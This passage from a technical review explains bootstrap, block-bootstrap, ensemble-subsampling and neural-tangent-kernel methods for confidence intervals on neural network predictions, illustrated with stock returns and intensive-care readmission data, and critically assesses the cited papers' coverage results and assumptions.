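where R_t is the average of month t's residuals, weighted by the portfolio's representer. Since the draws are independent with variance one, the variance of the new forecasts is (1/T²) Σ R_t². The closed-form standard error has the same structure but takes its weights from a Fourier regression, whereas here they come from the network's own response to new data. Theorem 3, which says that the interval's coverage approaches 1 − α, therefore needs no assumptions about the Fourier series. It keeps the assumptions about the network, including the limit on its size.

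Shortening the retraining greatly reduces computation. In the simulation, the original network trained for 500 epochs, and the networks retrained on the 100 resamples trained for 10 epochs each. Retraining therefore took 1,000 epochs in total instead of 50,000, a fiftyfold reduction. Including the original network's 500 epochs, the totals are 1,500 and 50,500, and the reduction is about 34-fold. The networks for real stock returns trained for only 100 epochs, so retraining for 10 epochs per resample would reduce the computation tenfold.

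### Who shares the random draw

Using one draw per month matters far more than the value of k. For the earlier constant-only forecast of 500 stocks over 240 months, the correct standard error is 0.29%.

| Stocks and months that share a draw | Bootstrap standard error | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All stocks in the same month | 0.29% | 95% |
| All months of the same stock | 0.026% | 14% |
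| None (a new draw for every return) | 0.029% | 15% |

A separate draw for every return randomizes the signs within each month, so the common shocks cancel across stocks. One draw per stock also fails, because it multiplies all of a stock's residuals by the same number, so only their average over the 240 months matters. The fitted constant has already absorbed the average common shock, so those averages contain only company-specific noise.

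Liao and colleagues tested all three schemes on simulated returns. They generated the data from a model with three common factors, with means and covariances taken from Eugene Fama and Kenneth French's market, size and value factors in 2015–2017. Each of the 500 simulated stocks had 80 characteristics that persisted from month to month. A stock's exposures to the factors were nonlinear functions of these characteristics, such as the product of the first two or the median of all 80. Company-specific noise made up about half of the typical stock's variance. The small network described earlier was used to forecast the average return of all 500 stocks from 240 months of data.

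Liao and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times. Each time, they divided the forecast's error by a bootstrap standard error to get a t-statistic, which should follow the standard normal curve if the bootstrap measures the uncertainty correctly. The t-statistics fitted the curve well with one draw per month, but spread far beyond it with one draw per stock or per return. The researchers conclude that misusing the bootstrap in this way "vastly understates the uncertainty".

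That is strong evidence about the draws, because the failures are large and theory predicts them, but weaker evidence that a 95% interval has 95% coverage. Liao and colleagues show histograms but give no coverage rates, and a histogram can look normal even when coverage is off by a few percentage points. They also computed the standard error from the interquartile range of the 100 new forecasts, so the simulation did not test the quantile in step 5. The simulated shocks were normal and independent over time, which makes the task easier than with real returns.

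The general rule is to resample the unit whose observations share the dominant shock. That unit is the month for stocks, and it would be the hospital for patients whose results depend heavily on where they were treated. The pairs bootstrap follows this rule if the analyst draws whole months or whole hospitals with replacement.

When in doubt, the larger unit is usually safer. A draw per month also captures company-specific noise, because R_t contains every residual of the month, whereas a draw per return misses the common shocks completely. However, using larger units leaves fewer independent ones. The simulation's 240 months are enough for a reasonable estimate of a variance, but an analyst with 12 hospitals would have very little to resample.

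### When shocks last longer than a month

Using one draw per month assumes that shocks in different months are independent. It handles calm and turbulent periods well, since each month's residuals keep their size. But it gives neighbouring months unrelated signs, which removes any tendency for good months to follow good months. Suppose the common shock has a correlation of 0.1 between consecutive months, and the correlation decays geometrically over longer gaps. The variance of the average shock is then 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22, times its value under independence. The bootstrap standard error would be about 10% too small, and a nominal 95% interval would have coverage of about 92%.

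Liao and colleagues recommend the block bootstrap for such data. The analyst cuts the history into blocks of consecutive months, draws blocks with replacement until the new history is as long as the original, and retrains. This keeps all stocks together within each month and preserves correlations inside each block. Blocks may overlap, and in a variant called the stationary bootstrap their lengths are random.

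Short blocks break too many links between months, while long ones leave too few blocks to draw from. In a working paper, Andrews (1999) showed that the best block length for accurate intervals grows in proportion to the fourth root of the sample size, so sixteen times as much data only doubles it. For 240 months the fourth root is about 4, but the constant of proportionality depends on the data.

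*A Projection-Based ARIMA Framework for Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) resamples the series in blocks and reruns its whole two-stage estimation on each resampled series. The quantiles of the new forecasts give a confidence interval for the average outcome. Adding a random noise term to each forecast before taking the quantiles gives a prediction interval for the outcome itself. Rerunning every stage matters because the intervals would otherwise leave out the uncertainty from any step that the analyst fits only once, such as selecting the inputs.

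### From Newton steps to training epochs

The idea of stopping early comes from econometrics. *Bootstrap Testing in Nonlinear Models* (Davidson and MacKinnon, 1997; journal version 1999) proposed a way to bootstrap test statistics without solving a hard optimisation problem for every resample. The method solves the problem once, on the real data, and then takes a few steps of Newton's method from that solution for each resample. A Newton step uses the slope and curvature of the fitting criterion to move to where the minimum would be if the criterion were exactly quadratic.

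Very few steps are enough because the starting point is good and the method converges fast. The original estimate is typically about n^(−1/2) away from the resample's estimate. One Newton step reduces the distance to order n⁻¹, and a second reduces it to order n⁻². With n = 100, leaving constants aside, the distance falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and then to 0.0001. Quasi-Newton methods, which approximate the curvature, multiply the distance by a factor of order n^(−1/2) at each step, so two steps bring it to 0.001. The bootstrap itself usually has an error of order n^(−3/2) or n⁻², so Davidson and MacKinnon argue that there is no point in computing each estimate more precisely than that. For likelihood ratio tests, which compare the fit of a model with and without a restriction, two steps are enough.

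Andrews (2002), in *Higher-Order Improvements of a Computationally Attractive "k"-Step Bootstrap for Extremum Estimators*, proved that the shortened bootstrap matches the accuracy of the full one to a higher order than ordinary asymptotic theory provides. The proof covers several versions of Newton's method, both for independent data and for data resampled in blocks.

These results do not apply to neural networks because they assume a criterion with smooth curvature and an invertible matrix of second derivatives. A ReLU network has kinks, and its criterion is flat along some directions in weight space. An epoch of training also differs from a Newton step. Liao and colleagues train with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight without computing the matrix of second derivatives.

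Theorem 3 does not fill the gap either. It is stated for the k-step interval, but Liao and colleagues say at the start of the proof that they cover only "fully trained bootstrap neural networks", meaning networks that exactly minimise squared error on the artificial returns. They do not specify in the proof how large k must be. The support for stopping after 10 epochs comes from the simulation.

Stopping too early makes the interval too narrow. At k = 0, every new forecast equals the old one and q is zero. As k grows, the new forecasts move toward their fully trained values. With 120,000 observations in batches of 10,000, the batch size that Liao and colleagues used for real returns, ten epochs contain 120 updates. Plain gradient descent can use a step size that reaches the minimum along the direction of highest curvature in one update. In a direction with a hundredth of that curvature, each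 update then closes 1% of the remaining gap, and 120 updates close about 70% of the initial gap. If all the uncertainty in the forecast lay in that direction, the standard error would be about 30% too small and a nominal 95% interval would have about 83% coverage.

The flat directions tend to matter most. In a linear regression, the variance of an estimate along a direction is inversely proportional to the curvature, so the estimate is most uncertain in the directions where training moves it slowest. Adam reduces the problem by taking relatively larger steps for weights with small gradients, but 10 epochs may still be too few. A simple check is to double k and see whether q grows.

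### What a warm start leaves out

Even with a large k, all the resampled networks start from the same fitted weights, so the interval mostly omits training randomness. In the earlier example, where estimation uncertainty of 0.4% and training randomness of 0.3% combined to 0.5%, a nominal 95% interval from a bootstrap that captures only the 0.4% would have about 88% coverage. The analyst can average enough networks to make training randomness negligible, or start every resample from new random weights, but either choice gives up much of the computation saved.

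The weights a network starts with can still affect its performance after training. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019), image classifiers trained on half the data and then on all of it did worse on new images than classifiers trained on all the data from random starting weights. Their accuracy on the training images was no worse, so the difference did not show up in the training error.

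*Uncertainty Quantification in CNN Through the Bootstrap of Convex Neural Networks* (2026) raises a related objection to starting training on each resample from the previous resample's network. An ordinary network would settle in the nearest local minimum, so its predictions would depend on cases outside its own resample, which invalidates the bootstrap. The paper instead uses a convex network, for which training reaches the global minimum from any starting point.

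Liao and colleagues start training from ĝ for every resample, so no information passes from one resample to the next. But ĝ is also the true function for the artificial data, so each resampled network starts at the right answer. The original network started from random weights and had to learn g. If its training got stuck at a poor solution, the bootstrap cannot reproduce that failure.

### How many resamples

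With B = 100 resamples, the 95% quantile depends on the five or six largest deviations. If the new forecasts follow a normal curve, the half-width q should be 1.96 standard errors, but its estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.19 standard errors, or 9.5% of its value. An estimate one standard deviation too low gives about 92% coverage, and one that is too high by the same amount gives about 97%.

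These errors nearly cancel in average coverage, but they matter for abstention. Suppose the correct half-width is 0.78% and an investor's forecast is 0.80%, just large enough that she should trade. Chance alone would make her abstain about 40% of the time with 100 resamples, and still about 20% of the time with 1,000.

The interquartile range that Liao and colleagues used in the simulation is no steadier. With 100 resamples, it estimates the standard error with a relative error of about 12%, compared with 7% for the standard deviation of the new forecasts. They chose it because, unlike the standard deviation, it is guaranteed to be consistent (to approach the right value in large samples). A few retrained networks with extreme forecasts can distort the standard deviation.

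Davidson and MacKinnon advise choosing the number of resamples, B, so that α(B + 1) is a whole number. For α = 5%, 99 and 999 meet this condition, but 100 does not. The k-step method makes 999 resamples practical because training for 10 epochs on each takes 9,990 epochs in total, a fifth of the number needed to train fully on 100 resamples.

### A bootstrap with a coverage guarantee

None of the methods so far widens the interval to allow for bias. In *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks*, Madrid Padilla, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2025) widen it for independent data by comparing the resampled networks with real outcomes. They split the data into four equal parts.

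1. On the first part, train a network f̂ to estimate the average outcome.
2. On the second part, compute the residuals of f̂ and train another network to predict their squares. This estimates how the noise variance depends on the inputs. Divide each residual by its estimated standard deviation.
3. For the inputs in the third part, create artificial outcomes from f̂, the estimated variance and randomly drawn standardised residuals. Train a new network on them, and repeat B + B̃ times.
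4. On the fourth part, measure the mean squared error of B of these networks against the real outcomes. Take a very high quantile of the B errors, subtract the estimated noise variance and add a safety margin. Call the result a.
5. Average the forecasts of the other B̃ networks and put the interval around that average, with half-width Δ = 2√(a/(αB̃)) + b, where b is a further allowance for bias.

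They prove (Theorem 5) that the interval contains the true average with probability at least 1 − α, assuming that the outcomes stay within a known bound, training finds the exact minimum, and B is very large compared with B̃/α². A version with simple fixed values for the allowances also assumes that the mean and variance functions are built from smooth functions of a few inputs each and that the sample is large enough.

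Madrid Padilla and colleagues compared this version with three others on simulated data, using five pairs of mean and variance functions with 2 to 10 inputs and samples of 20,000 to 100,000 cases. The others were the pairs bootstrap, the residual bootstrap using the quantiles of the retrained forecasts from step 3, and *Neural Bootstrapper* (2020). This last method is fast because it trains one network with random case weights as an extra input, so the analyst can get each new forecast by feeding in new weights instead of retraining. The ranges below cover all five settings and all sample sizes.

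| Method | Coverage at nominal 90% | At nominal 95% | At nominal 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid Padilla and colleagues | 90–92% | 95–96% | 99–100% |
| Residual bootstrap | 33–53% | 13–39% | 15–45% |
| Pairs bootstrap | 77–97% | 53–96% | 45–97% |
| *Neural Bootstrapper* | 78–89% | 50–95% | 46–98% |

The new method did much better, which Madrid Padilla and colleagues attribute to its allowance for bias. But something is wrong with the results for the competing methods. The interval between the 0.5% and 99.5% quantiles of a set of forecasts must contain the interval between the 5% and 95% quantiles, so coverage cannot fall as the nominal level rises. Yet in one setting with 20,000 cases, the pairs bootstrap's coverage fell from 89% at the nominal 90% level to 54% at 95% and 45% at 99%, and its intervals became shorter. Random variation between simulations is unlikely to explain so large a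 drop. The comparison is therefore poor evidence of how badly the ordinary bootstraps perform.

The guarantee also doesn't explain the new method's good coverage. Theorem 5 requires Bα²/B̃ to be large, but the simulations used B = 1,500 and B̃ = 1,000, which makes this ratio 0.015 at the 90% level. At that level, b in the theorem's general form is about 68 times the typical error of a resampled network. The version in the table replaces b with 1/(100 log² n), or about 0.0001 for 20,000 cases. Nearly all the width then comes from √(a/(αB̃)), which an analyst can almost halve by training four times as many networks. Training more networks adds no data and doesn't correct the errors of f̂, so coverage must eventually fall.

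Chang and colleagues also prove a coverage result, for a bootstrap that generates artificial outcomes with a diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators. Their convergence rates show that the model learns the distribution of outcomes given the inputs. But to prove the intervals valid, they also assume that the spread of the resampled estimates matches the true sampling spread at the relevant scale, which is the main thing a user would want proved.

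Another limitation of Madrid Padilla and colleagues' interval for abstention is that its half-width Δ is the same for every x, and its coverage is an average over the population of inputs. Abstaining whenever the interval includes zero therefore means ignoring every forecast smaller in magnitude than Δ. An investor could not use it to tell a 0.6% forecast for a typical company from a much less reliable 0.6% forecast for an unusual one. The k-step bootstrap gives each forecast its own half-width, but it has no proof that covers early stopping.

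## Averaging networks trained on subsamples

Abstaining on the least certain cases requires intervals whose width varies from case to case. In *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models*, Meng and Li (2025) developed the ensemble subsampling method to provide such intervals. The method trains many networks on random subsamples of the data, averages their predictions, and uses the same networks to estimate the standard error. It also handles yes-or-no outcomes and counts, whose noise depends on the inputs.

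The idea comes from random forests, which average many decision trees. Wager and Athey used this approach for forests in *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015), and Fei and Li applied it to neural networks with continuous outcomes in *U-learning for Prediction Inference via Combinatory Multi-Subsampling* (2024). Meng and Li's version has four steps.

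1. Draw r of the n cases at random without replacement. Do this B times to get B subsamples.
2. Train a network on each subsample and record its prediction f̂_b(x).
3. Average the B predictions. Call the average f̄(x).
4. Estimate the standard error from how the predictions depend on which cases were in the subsample. The 95% interval is f̄(x) ± 1.96 standard errors.

The interval is for the averaged prediction f̄(x), so the user should act on f̄(x) rather than on the prediction of one network trained on all the data. Averaging a thousand or more networks also removes almost all training randomness, a source of variation that the k-step bootstrap mostly omits. The same networks can be used for every x, so a hospital can train them once and compute an interval for each new patient.

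For a yes-or-no outcome, the network predicts the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes. For a count, it predicts the logarithm of the expected count. Meng and Li build the interval on that scale and then convert its endpoints to probabilities or expected counts. If the average log-odds are 1.0 and the standard error is 0.31, the interval for the log-odds runs from 0.39 to 1.61. After conversion, the predicted probability is 73%, with an interval from 60% to 83%.

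### Why the average is approximately normal

Nobody knows the distribution of a single network's prediction. The average prediction of networks trained on all possible subsamples of r cases is easier to study because it is a U-statistic, an average of the same function over every subset of a given size. Here, the function's value is the prediction at x of a network trained on the r cases in the subset. The function must not depend on the order of the cases, though the theory allows it to include some randomness.

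Let h(z) be the expected prediction of a network whose subsample includes the case z, minus the expected prediction of a network trained on r random cases. The Hoeffding decomposition then splits the average into the effects of single cases and the effects of combinations:

f̄(x) − E f̄(x) = (r/n) Σ h(zᵢ) + effects of pairs, triples and larger groups

The factor r/n appears because each case is in a fraction r/n of the subsamples. The terms in the sum over single cases are independent, so by the central limit theorem the sum is approximately normal, whatever the distribution of an individual network's predictions. Its variance is r²ξ/n, where ξ is the variance of h(z), or equivalently the covariance between the predictions of two networks whose training sets have exactly one case in common.

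A simple check of the variance formula r²ξ/n is to replace the network with the average of the outcomes in the subsample. Then h(z) is (y − μ)/r, where μ is the true average, and the formula reduces to σ²/n, the usual variance of a sample mean. The analyst can get each case's contribution directly from the subsamples, and so doesn't need a representer.

### The infinitesimal jackknife

Let J_bi be 1 if case i is in subsample b and 0 otherwise, and let J̄ᵢ be its average over the B subsamples. Define

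Z_bi = (J_bi − J̄ᵢ)(f̂_b(x) − f̄(x))

Vᵢ = (1/B) Σ_b Z_bi

Vᵢ is the covariance between including case i and the prediction at x. If a patient is in half of the subsamples, and the networks trained with her predict log-odds 0.02 higher on average than those trained without her, then V is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.005. Meng and Li's variance formula is

SE² = n(n−1)/(n−r)² × [ Σᵢ Vᵢ² − (1/(B(B−1))) Σᵢ Σ_b (Z_bi − Vᵢ)² ]

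The sum of Vᵢ² combines the influence of the individual cases. This approach is called the infinitesimal jackknife, after the older jackknife, which removes one case at a time and recomputes the estimate. Peng, Mentch and Stefanski (2021), in *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife*, explain why it works by showing that, if every possible subsample is used, Vᵢ equals r/n times the gap between the average prediction of the networks that used case i and the average prediction of all the networks. That gap is the sample version of h(zᵢ). *V-statistics and Variance Estimation* (2019) uses much the same averages for subsamples in which a case can appear more than once.

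The factor n(n−1)/(n−r)² corrects for drawing subsamples from a finite dataset. Two subsamples that each contain half the data share many cases, so their predictions differ too little. For the plain average of outcomes, the factor makes the variance estimate exactly s²/n, where s² is the sample variance. With n = 700 and r = 364, the factor is about 4.3.

The subtracted term corrects for using a limited number of networks. Each Vᵢ contains some chance error, and squaring it creates a positive bias, even for a case with no influence. The bias is tiny for one case but adds up over all n. In the simulation of yes-or-no outcomes with n = 700 and r = n^0.9, the correction cut the average standard error from 0.40 to 0.31, the actual standard deviation of the predictions. About 40% of the uncorrected variance was therefore chance error. With 3,000 networks instead of 1,400, the average uncorrected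 standard error fell to 0.36, while the corrected one stayed at 0.31.

The formula is reliable only when single training cases affect the prediction much more than combinations of cases do. Peng and colleagues show that the finite-list factor makes the formula count the effects of pairs about twice and those of triples about three times, which inflates the standard error when subsamples are large. The estimate can also be too low. They found that the infinitesimal jackknife captured only about a quarter of the true variance for a bootstrap average of the largest value in a sample.

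### Choosing r and B

An average of networks each trained on r cases has the same bias as a single network trained on r cases, which is the reason to choose a large r. But if r equalled n, every subsample would be the same, and the analyst could not see how any one case affects the predictions.

Meng and Li set the subsample size r to n^γ, where n is the number of observations, and require γ to exceed a threshold that depends on how hard the function is to learn. For a function of 24 inputs made of smooth pieces with at most four inputs each, the threshold is 2/3, compared with 0.875 without that structure. They also want r to become a small fraction of n as n grows, but with γ = 0.9 this happens very slowly. For n = 700, r is 52% of the data, and it falls below 10% only when n exceeds ten billion. The support for γ = 0.9 therefore comes from simulations.

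The number of networks, B, should be at least on the order of n. Peng and colleagues warn that the uncorrected formula needs far more than n networks. Meng and Li's correction lowers this requirement because it removes the average chance error, and the remaining errors largely cancel across cases. With n = 700, their estimates stayed accurate when they reduced B to 400. Training one network took about two seconds, so training 1,400 would take about 45 minutes in sequence, or less in parallel.

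### Coverage in simulations

Meng and Li simulated yes-or-no outcomes and counts that depended on three of ten inputs. They used n = 400 or 700 training cases, subsamples of size r between n^0.8 and n^0.9, and 1,400 networks with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. They repeated each experiment 300 times with new training data and checked the intervals at 80 fixed test points. Coverage of nominal 95% intervals ranged from 88.6% to 94.6% and was lowest for counts with n = 400 and r = n^0.8. These figures are averages over the test points, so coverage could be lower for unusual cases.

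They also compared the method, using r = n^0.9, with four others. HulC splits the data into a few parts, computes an estimate from each, and uses the range of the estimates as the interval. Bayesian networks put a probability distribution on the weights, and deep ensembles train the same network from several random starts. The table shows coverage, with average interval length in brackets.

| Method | Yes/no, n = 400 | Yes/no, n = 700 | Counts, n = 400 | Counts, n = 700 |
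|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble subsampling | 94.6% (0.39) | 92.9% (0.26) | 94.3% (1.02) | 94.5% (0.72) |
| Naive bootstrap | 95.4% (0.57) | 96.7% (0.40) | 95.3% (1.28) | 97.1% (1.03) |
| Deep ensembles | 95.5% (0.59) | 96.8% (0.41) | 96.0% (1.33) | 97.9% (1.06) |
| HulC | 94.8% (0.71) | 94.9% (0.67) | 90.0% (1.40) | 92.8% (1.37) |
| Bayesian networks | 97.8% (0.68) | 65.7% (0.31) | 86.3% (1.55) | 73.2% (0.92) |

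Ensemble subsampling gave the shortest intervals in every setting, mostly because its predictions varied less. For yes-or-no outcomes with n = 700, their standard deviation was 0.31, against 0.46 for the naive bootstrap. But its coverage was slightly low, and Meng and Li concede that the bootstrap or the uncorrected standard error may sometimes be preferable for that reason. An investor or doctor who fears acting on a false signal might well accept the longer interval. The Bayesian results are weak evidence about Bayesian methods in general, since Meng and Li had difficulty tuning them.

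When coverage did fall well below 95%, the standard error was not to blame. These four settings all use counts and n = 700:

| Setting | Average bias | Actual standard deviation | Estimated standard error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, r = n^0.9 | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 94.5% |
| Standard network, r = n^0.8 | −0.17 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 90.7% |
| 20 inputs instead of 10, r = n^0.8 | −0.46 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 78.3% |
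| Four hidden layers of 30 neurons, r = n^0.8 | −0.47 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 72.9% |

The intervals have the right width, but bias shifts their center. *Scalable Subsampling Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also tries to measure this bias, by training on subsamples of different sizes and estimating how the bias changes with size. Meng and Li do not account for it.

### Readmission to intensive care

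Meng and Li applied the method to 2,632 intensive-care patients at one American hospital in 2014–2015, of whom 1,156 were readmitted at least once. The inputs were six laboratory tests, age, whether the patient came through the emergency department, and two severity scores. They trained on four fifths of the patients at a time, with r = 979 and B = 3,000, and predicted readmission for the remaining fifth.

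The networks ranked patients by risk as well as a random forest did, both with an AUC of 0.84. This means that in 84% of pairs of one readmitted patient and one who was not readmitted, the readmitted patient had the higher predicted risk. The networks' 95% intervals were 12.3 percentage points wide on average, compared with 22.5 for the forest. When Meng and Li increased the number of inputs from 10 to 46, the AUC did not change, but the networks' intervals widened to 30.6 points and the forest's narrowed to 16.1. Since nobody observes a patient's true probability of readmission, we can't tell from the data which intervals were right.

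Intervals can distinguish between patients with the same predicted risk. Suppose a hospital arranges extra follow-up for patients whose risk exceeds 50%, and the network predicts 45% for two of them. If one interval runs from 41% to 49% and the other from 25% to 67%, the first patient falls below the threshold, but the second interval includes 50%, so a doctor should decide. A wide interval can also be a reason to check the patient's data. Of the five patients with the widest intervals, two had extreme glucose readings and three had extreme white-cell counts. A doctor could repeat the test or look for a recording error.

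The intervals do not account for a change of hospital. Meng and Li tested the trained networks at a second hospital, where 111 of 2,289 patients were readmitted. At a threshold of 50%, the networks flagged 92% of the readmitted patients and 10% of the others, about 320 patients in total. Only about 32% of the flagged patients were readmitted, although the networks had predicted a risk above 50% for each. Meng and Li call the results encouraging, and the networks did still rank patients well by risk. However, the predicted probabilities were much too high, and the intervals do not reflect this error because they measure only estimation uncertainty at the first hospital.

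### Survival times

Ghosal, Meng and Li (2026), in *Beyond Consistency*, extend the method to the time until an event such as death, when some patients are still alive at their last follow-up. They use the Cox model, in which a patient's death rate at time t is

λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) exp(g(x))

Here λ₀ is a baseline rate common to all patients, and a network estimates g. Doctors usually want to compare two patients, and the logarithm of the ratio of their death rates is g(x₁) − g(x₂). Both estimates come from the same networks, so their errors are correlated. The variance of the difference is

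SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × covariance

The method estimates the covariance between two predictions by multiplying each case's influence on one by its influence on the other, with the same corrections as before. If both standard errors are 0.4 and the correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.4. Ignoring the correlation would give 0.57.

In simulations with 800 or 1,000 patients and 1,000 networks, coverage for single patients was 87–91% at r = n^0.85 and 92–95% at r = n^0.90 or n^0.95. Coverage for comparisons between two patients was 91–97%, partly because biases cancel. Coverage fell sharply as r approached n, even though the predictions stayed about as accurate. In the most nonlinear case with 800 patients, an ordinary Cox model with a linear g had 31% coverage.

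The paper also reports a lower mean absolute error than rival methods, but that comparison looks unsound. In the same case, it gives the method's mean absolute error as 0.14 and the standard deviation of its estimates as 0.40. Normally distributed estimates with that standard deviation would have a mean absolute error of at least 0.32.

Ghosal and colleagues then trained networks on data from 1,454 patients with lung cancer and drew confidence bands for the death rate relative to a reference patient, a 65-year-old man who had received chemotherapy. The bands widen at the extremes of age, tumor size, smoking history and body mass index, where there are few patients.

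### What the theory assumes about bias and training

For the intervals to have the right coverage, the bias must be small compared with the standard error of the average. This is a strict requirement because the variance of the average, r²ξ/n, is at most r/n times the variance of a single network. Meng and Li prove that a single network's squared error falls at close to the best possible rate (Theorem 3.5), but such a bound can't show that the bias is much smaller than the error.

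Their proof of normality (Theorem 3.7) nevertheless uses the bound in that way, and the step fails. If a network's squared error falls like r^−0.5, its variance must fall at least as fast, so the step works only if r is larger than n. The threshold for γ comes from the same reasoning, so it is at best a rough guide. The theorem instead depends on an assumption in Proposition 3.6 that the bias at x is at most a constant times the error of the best network of the chosen size. The network must also be larger than the one that would minimise total error, so that its best possible error is small.

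Ghosal and colleagues handle this more carefully by tying the permitted range of r to the size of the network and to how quickly one case's influence fades. But their upper limit reaches n^0.9 only for networks close to the largest size the theory allows, whereas their simulations worked best with r between n^0.90 and n^0.95.

Meng and Li also assume that training comes close to the global minimum. The gap can be about as large as the network's ordinary statistical error, a far more lenient condition than the exact minimum Liao and colleagues require. Still, nobody can verify this assumption for a real network, because the minimum is unknown. Training affected coverage in the simulations. For yes-or-no outcomes with n = 700 and r = n^0.9, coverage was 94.5% after 700 epochs and 90.0% after 300. Raising dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, from 10% to 50% lowered coverage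 from 92.9% to 86.1%.

Both papers also assume independent cases. With stock returns, the analyst would have to draw whole months to capture common shocks, and neither paper's theory covers sampling by month.

The theory also requires the number of nonzero weights to grow more slowly than the subsample size. The network in Meng and Li's simulations has 9,729 weights and trained on at most 364 cases at a time. They argue that dropout and a penalty on large weights keep it close to a sparse network. But neither sets many weights exactly to zero, so the good coverage at r = n^0.9 came from networks that the theorems do not describe.

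## Intervals for networks with more parameters than data

Meng and Li's network had about 27 weights for every training case. A network that large can usually fit its training data perfectly in many different ways, and the resulting networks make different predictions for new cases. The data therefore do not determine a single best network, although most of the theory so far requires them to.

Randomness in training determines which of these networks the analyst gets, and it can account for a large part of the error. In one simulation with two inputs, Huang and colleagues removed the effect of random initialization from a wide network's predictions. This cut the mean squared error by about 45% with 128 training cases and by about 87% with 1,024. The reduction was larger with more data because the added data had reduced other errors faster than the error from training randomness.

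### A wide network as a kernel regression

In a very wide network, each weight moves only slightly during training because the change in output is spread over so many weights. The output is then almost a linear function of the weights, and training amounts to a linear regression whose regressors are the slopes of the output with respect to each weight at the start of training. The neural tangent kernel K(x, x′), which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the sum over all weights of the slope at x times the slope at x′. It is large when a training step that raises the output at x′ also raises it at x. As the width grows, K stops depending on the random initial weights.

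Let s be the function that the network computes before training. With a small penalty λ on moving away from the starting weights, Huang and colleagues show that the fully trained network predicts

ĝ(x) = s(x) + Σ aᵢ(x) (yᵢ − s(xᵢ))

The factors aᵢ(x) depend on the kernel, the inputs and λ, but not on the outcomes or the network's initial function. That initial function is random, and training corrects it at x using the differences between the outcomes and its predictions at similar training cases.

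Suppose the only training case has outcome 1 and its factor at x is 0.5. One random start gives s(x) = 0.3 and s(x₁) = 0.1, so the trained network predicts 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. Another gives s(x) = −0.2 and s(x₁) = 0.2, so the trained network predicts −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. If untrained networks output zero on average, the average prediction over all starts is 0.5.

The network's random initial function s contributes s(x) − Σ aᵢ(x) s(xᵢ) to the prediction at x. This contribution is small near the training cases, where the corrections cancel s(x), and close to s(x) far from them. It does not depend on the outcomes. Outcome noise with variance σ² adds σ² Σ aᵢ(x)² to the variance of the prediction, so in this approximation training randomness matters most when outcomes contain little noise.

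### Subtracting the random start

Averaging many networks would remove the effect of the random starting weights, but Huang and colleagues do it with one auxiliary network. They train it from the same starting weights and on the same inputs as the main network, but set every outcome to the average output of an untrained network, which is zero under the usual way of drawing the weights. The auxiliary network's prediction is exactly the contribution of the starting weights, so they subtract it from the main network's prediction.

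In the example, the auxiliary network for the first start predicts 0.3 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.25, and subtracting this from 0.75 gives 0.5. For the second start it predicts −0.3, and subtracting this from 0.20 also gives 0.5. Although the auxiliary network is trained on zeros, it can output other values away from the training inputs, because gradient descent stops at the weights nearest the start that fit the zeros at those inputs.

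The corrected prediction equals the average of infinitely many networks when the kernel approximation is exact (Theorem 3.3). In the simulation with two inputs and 1,024 cases, the corrected prediction had about half the mean squared error of an average of five networks, which takes 2.5 times as much training.

### An interval from a few networks

Uncertainty from the data remains. Bootstrapping an average of five networks 100 times would mean training 500 networks, so Huang and colleagues use two methods that take less computation.

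In batching, the analyst splits the data into m batches and computes a corrected prediction from each. If S is the standard deviation of the m predictions, the interval is

average ± t × S/√m

where t comes from Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for estimating S from so few values. In the cheap bootstrap, she computes a corrected prediction from all the data and one from each of R resamples. The interval is the original prediction plus or minus t times the root mean square of the R deviations from it, with R degrees of freedom.

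Either method can work with four trained networks, using two batches or one resample. But the t critical value is then 12.7, and the average interval is about five times as wide as it would be if the standard error were known. The experiments used four batches (eight networks) or four resamples (ten networks), which in theory makes the average interval only about 50% or 33% wider, respectively, than with a known standard error. The width still has a standard deviation of roughly 40% of its average, compared with under 10% for an ordinary bootstrap with 100 resamples. An investor who abstains whenever the interval includes zero would therefore often do so because of chance variation in the width.

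Huang and colleagues tested both methods on two smooth functions of 2 to 16 inputs, with 128 to 1,024 cases and 100 repetitions per setting. They also used three real datasets, adding artificial noise to the recorded outcomes and treating one case's recorded outcome as the true average. For comparison, they included dropout intervals, which come from switching off random neurons at prediction time, and tuned them to be roughly as wide as their own intervals or wider. The table gives the range of coverage for nominal 95% intervals.

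| Data | Batching | Cheap bootstrap | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of sin(x) | 95–99% | 97–100% | 86–99% |
| Sum of x sin(x) | 94–100% | 94–100% | 85–99% |
| Real data with added noise | 98–100% | 93–100% | 68–90% |

For the first function with two inputs, where the true value was 0.20, the average width of the batching intervals fell from 0.044 to 0.015 as the sample grew from 128 to 1,024, close to the 1/√n rate in the theory. The cheap bootstrap's intervals should have been slightly narrower than batching's, but they were wider in every simulated setting, and three to five times as wide for the second function. This is probably because each resample omits some of the cases. When outcomes have almost no noise, most of the error comes from gaps between training inputs, and omitting cases enlarges those gaps.

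These good results come from a setting very different from stock returns. Noise accounted for less than 0.4% of the variance of the simulated outcomes, but it accounts for nearly all the variance of monthly returns. Each hidden layer had 32 neurons per training case, which would mean 3.84 million neurons per layer for 120,000 stock-months. Huang and colleagues also trained on all the data at once, which removes the randomness of data order, and limited training so the weights stayed near their starting values.

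The proofs divide by the limiting value of the penalty λ, so that value must stay above zero, and the intervals are therefore for a slightly smoothed version of g. The theory also assumes independent cases. An investor could try batches of consecutive months, since batching was developed to analyze simulations whose outputs are correlated over time, but Huang and colleagues do not prove that this works for networks.

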